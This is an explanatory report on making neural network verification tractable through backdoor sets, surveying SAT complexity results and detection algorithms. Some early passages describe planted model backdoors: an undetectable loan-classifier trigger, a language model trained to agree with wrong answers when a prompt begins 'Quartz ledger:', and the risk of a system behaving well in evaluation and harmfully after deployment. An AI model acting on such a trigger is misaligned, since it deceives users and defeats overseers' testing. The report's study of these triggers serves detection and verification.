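# Finding small sets of inputs or internal variables that make a learned model's behaviour verifiable

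## The verification problem and the idea of fixing a few variables

Neural network verification means proving statements about how a trained network behaves on every input in a stated range. A typical statement is that no small change to a certain photograph will alter the label the network gives it. Such proofs are intractable in the worst case, meaning that no known method is always both exact and fast. Researchers who work on logic problems of similar difficulty have found that some instances contain a small set of variables that accounts for most of the difficulty. For each way of fixing the values of those variables, the remaining problem is easy. The question is whether trained networks also contain such sets, and whether they can be found with a reasonable amount of computation.

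### Networks and specifications

Most networks in this literature are rectified linear unit (ReLU) networks. Numbers enter at the input layer and pass through one or more hidden layers of neurons. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant to get a value $z$, and outputs $\max(0, z)$. The neuron therefore has two phases: active, when $z \ge 0$ and the output is $z$, and inactive, when $z \le 0$ and the output is 0. It computes a linear function in either phase, so if no neuron could switch phases, the whole network would reduce to one linear function.

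A specification pairs a condition on a network's inputs with a condition on its outputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as either proving that every input meeting the first condition gives an output meeting the second, or finding a counterexample, an input that meets the first condition but whose output fails the second.

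Their example is local robustness. Suppose an image classifier $N$ computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. It gives a reference image $x_0$ the label $i_0$. The input condition allows every image $x$ whose pixels each differ from the corresponding pixels of $x_0$ by at most a small number $\epsilon$, written $\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The output condition requires $N(x)_{i_0} - N(x)_i > 0$ for every other label $i$, so that the classifier still picks $i_0$. A proof covers infinitely many images close to $x_0$, but it doesn't cover other photographs or show that $i_0$ is the correct label for $x_0$.

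### Why testing is not enough

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". One failed test shows that a model violates its specification, but passed tests are much weaker evidence that the model meets it, because they cover only the inputs tried. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers, and if each can move up or down by up to $\epsilon$, there are $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, combinations in which every number moves by the full $\epsilon$.

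An input lying between two tested ones will often behave like its neighbours, but somebody may have built the network so that it does not. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier and then checks its accuracy on held-out customers. A dishonest firm could train the classifier so that changing the last few bits of the requested amount guarantees approval. Such inputs are so rare among ordinary applications that spot checks will miss them. For one construction, they also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a tester who can only query the tampered classifier and the original cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two differ.

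Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained a small language model to answer questions correctly unless the prompt began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. The phrase is four tokens long (tokens are the word pieces a language model reads), and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. Even a tester who knew the phrase's length would have about $6 \times 10^{18}$ strings to try.

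### The cost of an exact answer

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The class coNP contains those for which every "no" has such a certificate. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. It is still unknown whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms (the P versus NP question), but most researchers expect that they do not.

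Verification can be called NP-complete or coNP-complete, depending on how the question is put, but the underlying difficulty is the same. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, asks whether the network's output stays at or below a threshold for every input in a box. A single input that pushes the output above the threshold shows that the network is unsafe, while "safe" is a claim about the whole box. Deciding whether such a bad input exists is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proposed this result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Deciding whether all inputs are good is coNP-complete, as Wurm (2026) records in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*.

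These worst-case results show that some networks are hard to verify, but Soltanalian states explicitly that his theorem does not show that typical trained networks are among them. Any hope for small sets of decisive variables depends on typical networks being easier to verify than the worst case. However, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from July 2025, reports that in practice formal verifiers either time out or give bounds too loose to be useful on networks with more than roughly ten million parameters.

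Two standard problems, one hard and one easy, help show where the difficulty lies. The hard one is satisfiability, or SAT. Its variables are either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or", and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) joins clauses with "and". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. SAT was the first problem proved NP-hard, yet by 2011 SAT solvers were solving formulas from applications with hundreds of thousands of variables (Gaspers and Szeider, 2011, *Backdoors to Satisfaction*). The usual explanation is that such formulas have hidden structure.

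The easy problem is linear programming, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function whose real-valued variables must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Polynomial-time algorithms can solve it.

A ReLU network is a linear program with switches in it. Bunel and colleagues give a toy network that shows this well. It has two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons:

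$$a = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad b = \max(0,\; -x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = -a - b.$$

The task is to prove that the output $y$ is always greater than −5. If we fix the phases in advance, say $a$ active and $b$ inactive, both maximum operators disappear and $y$ equals $-(x_1 + x_2)$. A linear program gives the smallest possible value of $y$ in this case, which is −4. Two neurons have four combinations of phases, so solving four linear programs decides whether the property holds. The difficulty is that $m$ neurons have $2^m$ combinations. Sälzer and Lange fix phases in this way to prove that the problem is in NP. The certificate is a choice of phases, and checking it only requires solving a linear program. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound.

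### Counting the cost in two numbers

Bounding the total number of neurons by a constant is of little use, since real networks have thousands or millions of them. We would like a running time that is exponential only in some small number $k$ describing the instance, and polynomial in its full size $n$. Parameterized complexity is the theory of such running times, and $k$ is called the parameter.

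A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$, where $f$ may grow arbitrarily fast but the exponent $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $k$. The larger class XP admits running times of the form $n^{f(k)}$, in the notation of *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025). These are also polynomial for each fixed $k$, but the exponent rises with $k$.

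For $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, $2^k \cdot n^2$ is about $10^9$ steps, which a machine doing a billion steps per second finishes in about a second, while $n^k$ is $10^{30}$ steps, which would take the same machine about 30 trillion years. Growth of the $n^k$ kind occurs in neural network verification. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) analyses the method that lists every region of input space on which the network is linear and solves linear programs on each. With $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, the list can have on the order of $n^d$ entries.

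Between FPT and XP lies a ladder of classes called the W-hierarchy:

$$\text{FPT} \subseteq \text{W}[1] \subseteq \text{W}[2] \subseteq \cdots \subseteq \text{W}[\text{P}] \subseteq \text{XP}.$$

*Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (2026) notes that the standard problem for W[1] is to find $k$ nodes in a graph that are all joined to one another. Froese and colleagues define the levels by asking whether a Boolean circuit can output "true" with exactly $k$ of its inputs true, where higher levels allow more large gates in a row. Hardness for W[1] or above plays the role that NP-hardness plays in the ordinary theory, and is strong evidence, but not proof, that a problem has no FPT algorithm.

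### Fixing k variables

Suppose an instance has $k$ two-valued variables such that, whichever values they take, the rest of the problem falls into a class that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. We can then solve the remaining problem for each of the $2^k$ ways of fixing those variables. If every case passes, the whole instance is verified, because the cases cover every possibility. The total running time is $2^k$ times a polynomial, so the exponential factor depends only on $k$. Gaspers and Szeider call such a set of variables a strong backdoor set, which we shorten to backdoor set, and they call the class of easy problems its base class.

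Here is a small case from logic:

$$(x \lor y \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y \lor w) \land (y \lor \lnot z).$$

Two of the clauses have three literals, and SAT with three literals per clause is NP-complete in general. Setting $x$ to true satisfies the first of these clauses and shortens the second to two literals. Setting $x$ to false satisfies the second and shortens the first. Either way, only two-literal clauses remain, and SAT on those takes polynomial time, so $x$ alone is a backdoor set.

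The toy network has one as well, because fixing the phase of neuron $a$ also determines the phase of $b$. If $a$ is active, then $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, so the sum inside $b$ is at most 0 and $b$ must be inactive. If $a$ is inactive, then $b$ must be active by the same reasoning. Two linear programs therefore replace four, and both give a minimum of −4. The saving is trivial at this size, but if the phases of 10 neurons determined those of 1,000 others, about a thousand linear programs would replace $2^{1010}$.

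Phases suit this scheme because each phase variable has only two possible values. Inputs are usually harder to enumerate because they are real numbers, as pixel values are, and have no finite list of settings. Some verifiers split an input's range into intervals, but the input can still vary within each interval. The count of $2^k$ applies to inputs only when each one has two possible values.

Whether any of this helps depends on three separate questions.

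- **Does a small set exist?** Some backdoor set always does, because one can fix every neuron. It is useful only if $k$ is small, roughly a modest multiple of $\log_2 n$, since $2^k$ is then still bounded by a power of $n$. The answer varies from network to network and from one specification to another.
- **Can anyone find it?** Gaspers and Szeider treat detecting a backdoor set and using it as separate steps, and the cost of detection can swamp the gain. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 neurons out of 1,000, so trying every set is hopeless even when a perfect one is there.
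- **Is the remainder really easy?** For a proof of safety it has to be easy in every one of the $2^k$ cases. A single stubborn case leaves the specification undecided, unless another case yields a counterexample.

Most of the exact theory of these questions comes from SAT. Nobody seems to have studied detecting backdoor sets for network verification as a problem in its own right, so a theorem about formulas only suggests what might be true of networks until someone proves the corresponding statement.

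### Two meanings of "backdoor"

The word "backdoor" also has a different and better-known meaning in AI security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute (2025), defines a backdoor pattern as a change to the input that triggers behaviour chosen by an attacker who has poisoned the model. Its example is a square of white pixels that forces a particular label. The loan classifier and the "Quartz ledger:" model have backdoors of this kind. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the word in the same way and warns that a system may behave well throughout training and evaluation and turn harmful only under conditions that arise after deployment.

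In this report, a planted trigger is a particular pattern of input values that somebody introduced and that does harm. A backdoor set is a set of variables with no preferred values. It can exist without anyone having planted it, and it helps whoever wants to verify the network. A network can have either one without the other.

The computational problems differ too. Verifying a specification means settling one claim about all inputs. Detecting a planted trigger means deciding whether there exists a pattern that works for all the inputs in question. Wurm proves that this problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$ when triggers are built from a finite set of values. This class is one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy, whose levels correspond to alternations of "there exists" and "for all". Unless that hierarchy collapses, which few expect, a polynomial number of ordinary robustness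 checks cannot replace the search for a trigger. A fast verifier built on small backdoor sets would therefore not be enough to detect planted triggers quickly.

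## Backdoor sets in satisfiability problems

By 2003, SAT solvers could handle formulas with up to a million variables and five million clauses from planning and automatic design checking, which worst-case theory gave no reason to expect. Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003) developed the idea of a backdoor set in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* to explain this performance. They could not rely on average-case analysis, which needs a probability distribution over instances, because nobody knew how to write one down for the formulas engineers produce. They looked instead for a property that practical formulas might share and that would let them prove good running times.

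One clue was that when a solver makes random choices, many of its runs on a formula are short and a few are enormously long. Williams (2013) explains this with a toy model in a later talk, *Substructure in SAT*. Suppose a formula has one special variable that makes everything else easy, and at each step the solver misses it with probability $p$. A run that picks $k$ other variables first takes about $2^k$ steps and occurs with probability roughly $p^k$. Each extra miss doubles the running time but makes the run only somewhat less likely, so very long runs are much more common than under a bell curve. The model also explains why it helps to stop a run early and start again, since the new run may pick the special variable at once. A backdoor set generalises that one variable to several.

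### Sub-solvers and the two definitions

Williams and his co-authors define "easy" relative to a particular fast procedure, which they call a sub-solver. It has to meet four conditions:

- It either solves an instance correctly, by returning a solution or declaring that none exists, or it gives up.
- It runs in polynomial time.
- It recognises an instance with no constraints left as true, and one with a contradictory constraint as false.
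- If it solves an instance, it also solves every instance that results from fixing one more variable.

The last condition means that adding variables to a backdoor set always gives another backdoor set. A solver that also fixes a few irrelevant variables takes somewhat longer, but it still benefits from fixing the relevant ones.

Let $F$ be a formula, $A$ a sub-solver and $B$ a non-empty set of variables. For an assignment $\tau$ to the variables in $B$, let $F[\tau]$ be what remains of $F$ after $\tau$ fixes them. The set $B$ is a strong backdoor set if $A$ solves $F[\tau]$ for every $\tau$, and a weak backdoor set if $A$ returns a satisfying assignment of $F[\tau]$ for at least one $\tau$. As before, "backdoor set" without an adjective means a strong one.

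Setting the variables in a weak backdoor set to the right values leads to a solution, so an unsatisfiable formula cannot have a weak backdoor set. If we encode "this network has a counterexample" as a formula, proving the network safe means proving the formula unsatisfiable. Weak sets could therefore help to find counterexamples, but only strong sets could help to prove that there are none.

### One formula, several base classes

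Here is a formula with four variables and five clauses:

$$(x \lor a \lor b) \land (x \lor \lnot a \lor c) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot x \lor a \lor \lnot c) \land (b \lor c).$$

Let the base class be formulas whose clauses have at most two literals, and consider the formula $(x \lor a \lor b) \land (x \lor \lnot a \lor c) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot x \lor a \lor \lnot c) \land (b \lor c)$. Setting $x$ to true satisfies the first two clauses and leaves $(\lnot b \lor \lnot c)$, $(a \lor \lnot c)$ and $(b \lor c)$. Setting $x$ to false satisfies the third and fourth clauses and leaves $(a \lor b)$, $(\lnot a \lor c)$ and $(b \lor c)$. Both remaining formulas are in the base class, so $\{x\}$ is a backdoor set.

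Now change the base class to Horn formulas, in which every clause has at most one positive (un-negated) literal. These are easy because we can start with every variable false and make true only the ones that some clause forces. Here $\{x\}$ is no longer enough, since $(b \lor c)$ has two positive literals and does not contain $x$. The first clause has three positive literals, so any backdoor set must include at least two of $x$, $a$ and $b$. The pair $\{x, a\}$ fails because it leaves $(b \lor c)$ untouched, and $\{a, b\}$ fails because setting $a$ to true leaves $(x \lor c)$. The pair $\{x, b\}$ works:

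| $x$ | $b$ | Clauses left |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | $(\lnot c)$, $(a \lor \lnot c)$ |
| true | false | $(a \lor \lnot c)$, $(c)$ |
| false | true | $(\lnot a \lor c)$ |
| false | false | $(a)$, $(\lnot a \lor c)$, $(c)$ |

The pair $\{x, c\}$ is a weak backdoor set to Horn but not a strong one. When both variables are true, only the clauses $(\lnot b)$ and $(a)$ remain, and they form a satisfiable Horn formula. When $x$ is false, either value of $c$ leaves the clause $(a \lor b)$, which is not Horn.

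Real solvers rely more on simplification rules than on such classes. The most important rule is unit propagation: when a clause has only one literal left, the solver makes that literal true, simplifies the formula and repeats. If the sub-solver uses only unit propagation, the smallest backdoor sets for our formula have three variables, for example $\{x, a, b\}$. Another common rule, pure literal elimination, applies when a variable appears with only one sign, and gives it the value that satisfies all its clauses. If the sub-solver uses both rules, $\{c\}$ alone is a backdoor set. Both the size and the members of a smallest backdoor set therefore depend on the sub-solver. For a ReLU network with some of its phases fixed, the sub-solver could be a linear program.

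### What a small set buys

A backdoor set of $k$ variables cuts the work to $2^k$ calls to the sub-solver, but we usually don't know the set in advance. The simplest way to find one is to try every set of one variable, then every set of two, and so on, which takes about $\binom{n}{k} 2^k$ calls. One logistics planning formula in the 2003 paper has 6,783 variables and a weak backdoor set of 12. Trying all values of those 12 variables takes at most 4,096 calls, but trying every set of 12 would take about $8 \times 10^{40}$. This search is not practical, but Williams and colleagues prove that it is exponentially faster than trying all $2^n$ assignments if $k$ is below about $n/4.4$.

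Random guessing takes fewer calls than trying every set of $k$ variables. We can draw a random set of $t$ variables, with $t$ larger than $k$. If it contains the whole backdoor set, it is itself a backdoor set, by the fourth condition. With $t = 2k$ and $k = 12$, the number of calls falls from $4{,}096 \binom{n}{12}$ to about $12 \binom{n}{12}$. This removes almost all of the factor $2^k$ but leaves the factor $\binom{n}{k}$, the number of possible sets.

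Their third analysis removes that factor too, by assuming that the solver's rule for choosing variables picks one from the backdoor set with probability at least $1/h$ each time, where $h$ is a constant. The first $k$ picks all come from the set with probability at least $h^{-k}$, and random values for them are right with probability at least $2^{-k}$. About one short run in $(2h)^k$ succeeds, and the solver restarts after each failure. The expected number of runs is polynomial in $n$ when $k$ is at most a constant times $\log n$. For $h = 2$ and $k = 12$, the expected number is about 17 million.

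Williams and his co-authors think this is close to what good solvers do, and they report finding such rules in practice. But the theorem assumes the rule, so it explains fast solving only to the extent that solvers do pick the right variables that often. There are also better ways to search for backdoor sets to some base classes. Nishimura, Ragde and Szeider (2004) proved that detecting strong backdoor sets to Horn or two-literal formulas is fixed-parameter tractable.

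### How small the sets are in practice

To measure the size of backdoor sets in five satisfiable formulas, Williams and colleagues modified Satz-rand, a randomised version of the solver Satz. They recorded the variables on which it branched and the smallest number it had to set before its simplification rules easily found a solution. The logistics formula needed 12 of its 6,783 variables, or 0.18%. The other four needed between 14 and 53, out of 1,235 to 8,704. These are the smallest weak backdoor sets found in the runs, and smaller ones may exist.

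Dilkina, Gomes and Sabharwal (2008) measured strong backdoor sets in *Tradeoffs in Backdoors*, mostly on unsatisfiable formulas, which are the relevant case for proofs of safety. The table gives set size as a share of all variables for one group of formulas from each of their four domains. A formula is renamable Horn if swapping certain variables with their negations throughout makes it Horn.

| Formulas | Variables | Horn | Renamable Horn | Unit propagation | Satz |
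|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 1,500 | 66.67% | 16.73% | 0.80% | 0.07% |
| Logistics planning | 38,364 | 48.93% | 48.92% | 3.19% | 0% |
| Equilibria in games | 5,000 | 67.80% | 66.80% | 0.15% | under 0.01% |
| Car configuration | 1,789 | 12.54% | 4.81% | 12.97% | 0.65% |

Some columns give exact minima and others give upper bounds. Dilkina and her co-authors computed the minima for the two Horn classes by integer programming. For renamable Horn, these are minima only among sets of variables whose deletion leaves a renamable Horn formula, and strong sets can be exponentially smaller. The figures for unit propagation and Satz are upper bounds. To get them, Dilkina and her co-authors ran Satz-rand many times with different random seeds, let each run finish its proof, and kept the smallest set of variables that the simplification rules had not set. The zero for logistics planning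 means that Satz solved those formulas without branching.

In the graph colouring row, the task is to colour a graph with three colours so that neighbouring nodes differ. Each node has three variables, one per colour. The clause saying that a node has some colour contains three positive literals, and a Horn clause may contain only one, so we have to fix two of the three variables at every node, or 66.67% of all variables. But the generator hid four mutually adjacent nodes in each graph, and these cannot be coloured with three colours. Fixing their 12 variables, 0.8% of the 1,500 in total, therefore always produces a contradiction, however large the rest of the graph is. A sub-solver that detects contradictions can exploit the fact that this one is confined to a few variables, while the definition of Horn takes no account of it.

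Results for strong sets are less encouraging on satisfiable formulas. For one car configuration formula with 1,909 variables and many solutions, the best weak set for Satz had 18 variables and the best strong set had 153. A strong set has to work for every assignment, including those that a solver looking for one solution would never visit.

How a formula is written can also affect the size of its backdoor sets. Dilkina and colleagues ran four preprocessors, programs that simplify a formula before the search starts, on circuit-fault formulas. For one formula, the best known set for Satz grew from 44 variables to 179 after one preprocessor, while another preprocessor solved the formula outright. These sizes are upper bounds, so some of the growth may only mean that Satz-rand searched less well. Still, two encodings of the same problem may not have equally small backdoor sets, and a neural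 network can be encoded in more than one way.

### Random formulas

Researchers usually contrast structured formulas with random 3-SAT formulas, which consist of randomly generated three-literal clauses. Kilby, Slaney and colleagues (2005), in *Backbones and Backdoors in Satisfiability*, cite earlier studies reporting that many structured formulas have small backdoor sets and random ones do not. Their own measurements are consistent with this but come from small formulas. The smallest weak sets they found for Satz averaged 0.76 variables in formulas with 20 variables, 1.6 in those with 50, and 4.6 in those with 100. These averages are 3 to 5% of the variables, compared with 0.18% for the logistics formula. The first two averages come from systematic search and the third from local search, which may miss smaller sets. For strong sets, they tested every combination of up to three variables,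 which was feasible only for formulas with up to 50 variables.

Williams states a theorem that random formulas with enough clauses per variable almost always need backdoor sets containing a fixed fraction of all variables, if the sub-solver handles two-literal or Horn formulas. The clauses are spread evenly over the variables, so the variables in a small set appear in too few of them. Proofs about SAT do not establish whether trained networks resemble random formulas or car-configuration formulas in this respect, so this has to be tested empirically.

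Kilby and his co-authors also tested whether the size of the set predicts how hard a formula is for Satz. For strong sets it does to some extent. In the small formulas, size accounted for up to about 60% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of search steps. For weak sets, the correlation vanished in formulas with 100 or more variables. They also checked whether backdoor sets contain the variables that have the same value in every solution. In the 20-variable formulas, none of these variables appeared in any smallest weak set, although they might seem the natural ones to fix. The overlap stayed modest in larger formulas.

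A formula that a solver handles quickly need not have a small backdoor set. Williams points out that it might have only large ones, but so many that the solver finds one however it searches. For the same reason, fast verification of a network would be weak evidence that a small set exists.

### Knowing the set but not the values

After finding a backdoor set, a solver must still find the right values for its variables. In *Existence versus Exploitation*, Hemaspaandra and Narváez (2020) prove that this step can be hard even when finding the set is easy, assuming only that P is not equal to NP. For every whole number $j$, they construct a family of formulas that a fast algorithm can recognise. Each formula with $n$ variables has a strong backdoor set for unit propagation with at most $n^{1/j}$ variables, and a fast algorithm can find this set. Deciding whether the formulas are satisfiable is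 still NP-complete.

The proof pads any formula with $m$ variables by adding $m^j - m$ new variables, each in a clause of its own that makes it true. The result has $n = m^j$ variables. The original $m$ variables are a backdoor set, because once they have values, only one-literal clauses remain, plus perhaps a contradiction. These variables are easy to identify from the formula, but finding values for them that satisfy it means solving the original problem, which the padding does not make easier. With $m = 1{,}000$ and $j = 3$, the backdoor set contains one in every million variables and has $2^{1000}$ possible assignments.

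Padded formulas are artificial, and any solver would strip the padding off at once. But Hemaspaandra and Narváez show that if some problem in NP is hard on many inputs, then some families of this kind are hard almost as often. They present the result as a caution, and say that it does not make backdoor sets useless to solvers. It does mean that a backdoor set should not be judged by its share of the variables. The useful comparison is still between $k$ and $\log_2 n$. The construction cannot produce backdoor sets as small as a constant times $\log n$ unless P equals NP, because trying all their values would then solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

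By this measure, the published sizes look more mixed than they do as percentages. For the logistics formula, $\log_2 n$ is 12.7, so a set of 12 is excellent. The set of 53 in the 2003 paper is only 0.6% of its formula's variables, but it has about $9 \times 10^{15}$ assignments. The strong set of 153 in the car configuration formula has about $10^{46}$ assignments. Satz still finished its exhaustive search of that formula, so most branches must have ended after fixing only some of the 153 variables, and $2^k$ greatly overestimates the work here.

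## Finding a small backdoor set: algorithms and hardness

A small backdoor set is useful only if a solver can find it. Given a formula and a whole number $k$, the detection problem is to decide whether the formula has a backdoor set of at most $k$ variables for a given base class. There is one version for strong sets and one for weak sets. The brute-force search described earlier puts detection in XP, and we want to know for which base classes it is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT). For those classes, SAT is also FPT in the size of the smallest backdoor set.

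### Horn formulas and vertex covers

If the base class is Horn formulas and some clause contains two positive literals $u$ and $v$, every strong backdoor set must contain $u$ or $v$, as Nishimura, Ragde and Szeider (2004) observe in *Detecting Backdoor Sets with Respect to Horn and Binary Clauses*. If a set $B$ contains neither, some assignment to $B$ makes all the clause's literals from $B$ false. The clause still contains both $u$ and $v$ after this assignment, so the reduced formula is not Horn.

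Detecting strong backdoor sets to Horn can be treated as a graph problem. The graph has a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that both occur positively in the same clause. The strong backdoor sets to Horn are exactly the vertex covers of this graph, meaning the sets of nodes that contain at least one endpoint of every edge.

Here again is the five-clause formula from the previous section:

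$$(x \lor a \lor b) \land (x \lor \lnot a \lor c) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot x \lor a \lor \lnot c) \land (b \lor c).$$

The first clause gives the edges $xa$, $xb$ and $ab$, the second gives $xc$, and the last gives $bc$. The other two clauses give no edges because each has at most one positive literal. Since $x$, $a$ and $b$ form a triangle, a cover needs at least two of them, and $\{x, b\}$ is the only pair that also covers $xc$ and $bc$.

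The algorithm finds this set by branching. With $k = 2$, it might start from the edge $xa$ and first try putting $x$ in the set. It deletes $x$ from every clause, which leaves

$$(a \lor b) \land (\lnot a \lor c) \land (\lnot b \lor \lnot c) \land (a \lor \lnot c) \land (b \lor c),$$

with one more variable to choose. The clause $(a \lor b)$ offers $a$ or $b$. Choosing $a$ fails, because $(b \lor c)$ still has two positive literals and no choices are left. Choosing $b$ leaves only Horn clauses, so the algorithm returns $\{x, b\}$.

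Each step has two branches and the search goes at most $k$ levels deep, so the running time is proportional to $2^k N$, where $N$ is the total length of the formula. With 6,783 variables and $k = 12$, the search tree has at most 4,096 leaves, while a brute-force search would have about $2 \times 10^{37}$ sets of 12 variables to try. Faster vertex-cover algorithms reduce the factor $2^k$ to about $1.2738^k$, as Carbonnel, Cooper and Hebrard note in *On Backdoors To Tractable Constraint Languages*. For $k = 12$, that factor is about 18.

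The exponential dependence on $k$ probably cannot be removed altogether, because detection is NP-complete when $k$ may be large. Nishimura and her co-authors prove this by turning any graph into a formula with a clause $(u \lor v)$ for each edge. For the graph colouring formulas in the previous section, the smallest backdoor set to Horn has 1,000 of the 1,500 variables, and $1.2738^{1000}$ is about $10^{105}$. Integer programming still found that minimum, so the bound can be very pessimistic, but the set is useless because it has $2^{1000}$ assignments.

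### Two-literal clauses and hitting sets

When the target class is formulas with at most two literals per clause, the same argument applies to triples. If three variables occur in one clause, with or without negation, every strong backdoor set must contain at least one of them. Finding a strong backdoor set of size at most $k$ therefore means choosing at most $k$ variables that include at least one from every such triple.

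Our formula has three different triples: $\{x, a, b\}$, $\{x, a, c\}$ and $\{x, b, c\}$. Only $x$ is in all three, so $\{x\}$ is the only backdoor set of size one. The algorithm now has three branches at each step and takes time proportional to $3^k N$. For $k = 12$, the search tree has at most 531,441 leaves.

Both algorithms rely on the fact that whenever the current set is not enough, the formula contains a group of two or three variables, at least one of which must be added to the set. Gaspers, Misra and colleagues call such a group an obstruction in *Backdoors into Heterogeneous Classes of SAT and CSP*. Small obstructions keep the number of branches small. For these two classes, the algorithms can also check a candidate set by deleting its variables from every clause and examining what is left, without trying the set's $2^k$ assignments.

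### Why weak sets are harder to find

Nishimura and colleagues prove that detecting weak backdoor sets to either class is W[2]-hard, even though a weak set has to work for only one assignment. Their proof starts from the hitting set problem, which asks whether some $k$ elements hit every set in a given collection. When every set has at most three elements, a search tree solves the problem quickly, as above, but a set with 500 elements gives 500 branches. The problem is W[2]-complete when the sets can have any size.

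The reduction reads each set as a clause of positive literals. For example, the sets $\{p, q, r\}$, $\{p, s, t\}$ and $\{q, s, u\}$ become

$$(p \lor q \lor r) \land (p \lor s \lor t) \land (q \lor s \lor u).$$

The pair $\{p, q\}$ hits all three sets. Making both variables true satisfies every clause, and the empty formula that remains is in both base classes, so $\{p, q\}$ is a weak backdoor set. A set of variables that misses a clause is not a weak backdoor set. For example, $\{p, r\}$ misses the last clause, so $(q \lor s \lor u)$ remains whatever values $p$ and $r$ take, and it is neither Horn nor a two-literal clause. The weak backdoor sets of this formula are therefore exactly the hitting sets. The argument works for any collection whose sets have at least three elements, and padding smaller sets with copies of their elements extends it to other collections. An FPT algorithm for weak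 detection would thus give one for hitting set, and few researchers expect one to exist.

In their survey, Gaspers and Szeider extend this proof to every syntactic base class, meaning every class defined by the form of its formulas. They replace each clause with a small formula that is outside the base class but belongs to it once any one of the listed variables is true. They include $k + 1$ copies of each formula, each with its own internal variables, so $k$ internal variables cannot deal with all the copies.

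These proofs depend on long clauses. Suppose every clause has at most three literals, and the base class can be checked clause by clause, as Horn can. Any clause outside the class must then contain a variable from the weak set. Trying each of its variables with both values gives at most six branches per step and $6^k$ leaves, so weak detection is FPT. Nishimura and her co-authors suggest that weak sets are harder to find because the remaining formula must also be satisfiable, which its form alone does not settle. Clause length seems to matter at least as much, since that condition also applies when clauses are short.

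This difference is mildly encouraging for verification, because proofs of safety need strong sets, which are easier to find than weak ones for these two base classes.

### Mixed base classes

Strong detection also becomes hard when the base class is richer. One natural extension allows different assignments to lead to different easy classes. Gaspers, Misra and their co-authors give an example with clauses

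$$(x \lor \lnot a_1 \lor \cdots \lor \lnot a_n) \quad \text{and} \quad (\lnot x \lor b_i \lor c_i) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, n.$$

A backdoor set to Horn must contain $b_i$ or $c_i$ for every $i$, so it has at least $n$ variables. A backdoor set to two-literal formulas must contain at least $n - 1$ of the $n + 1$ variables in the long clause. But if different assignments may lead to different classes, $x$ alone is a backdoor set. Setting $x$ to false leaves one clause with only negative literals, which is Horn, and setting it to true leaves the two-literal clauses $(b_i \lor c_i)$.

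Finding sets for this combination of classes is still fixed-parameter tractable, but the 2014 algorithm runs in $2^{O(2^k)}$ times polynomial time. Since $2^{2^k}$ has 309 digits when $k = 10$, this algorithm is practical only for very small sets.

Combining Horn with anti-Horn formulas, in which each clause has at most one negative literal, makes detection W[2]-hard. The reason is easiest to see for hitting set instances whose sets all have at least two elements. Write each set as a clause of positive literals, as before, and add one long clause containing the negation of every element. Now let $B$ be a hitting set and consider its assignments:

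- If some variable in $B$ is false, it satisfies the long clause. Only positive literals remain, so the formula is anti-Horn.
- If every variable in $B$ is true, every positive clause is satisfied. At most the long clause remains, with only negative literals, so the formula is Horn.

If $B$ misses some set, setting every variable in $B$ to true leaves one clause with at least two positive literals and another with at least two negative literals, so the remaining formula is in neither class. Finding a small backdoor set therefore again means solving hitting set.

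In the extended version of that paper, Gaspers, Misra and colleagues (2015) classify every combination of five standard classes: Horn, anti-Horn, two-literal formulas, formulas satisfied by setting all variables to false (the all-false class), and formulas satisfied by setting all variables to true (the all-true class). Detection is polynomial for the all-false and all-true classes separately, but W[2]-hard for their union. A combination is hard exactly when it includes both a class from Horn and all-false and a class from anti-Horn and all-true. Bounding clause length makes detection FPT for every combination.

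Renamable Horn formulas cause a similar difficulty, because each assignment may require swapping different variables with their negations. Gaspers and Szeider prove that strong detection is W[2]-hard for this class too. The problem becomes FPT if we instead look for a set of variables whose deletion from all clauses leaves a renamable Horn formula, because one choice of swaps must then work for every assignment. Such a set is sometimes much larger than a strong backdoor set.

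### Sets for the rules that solvers use

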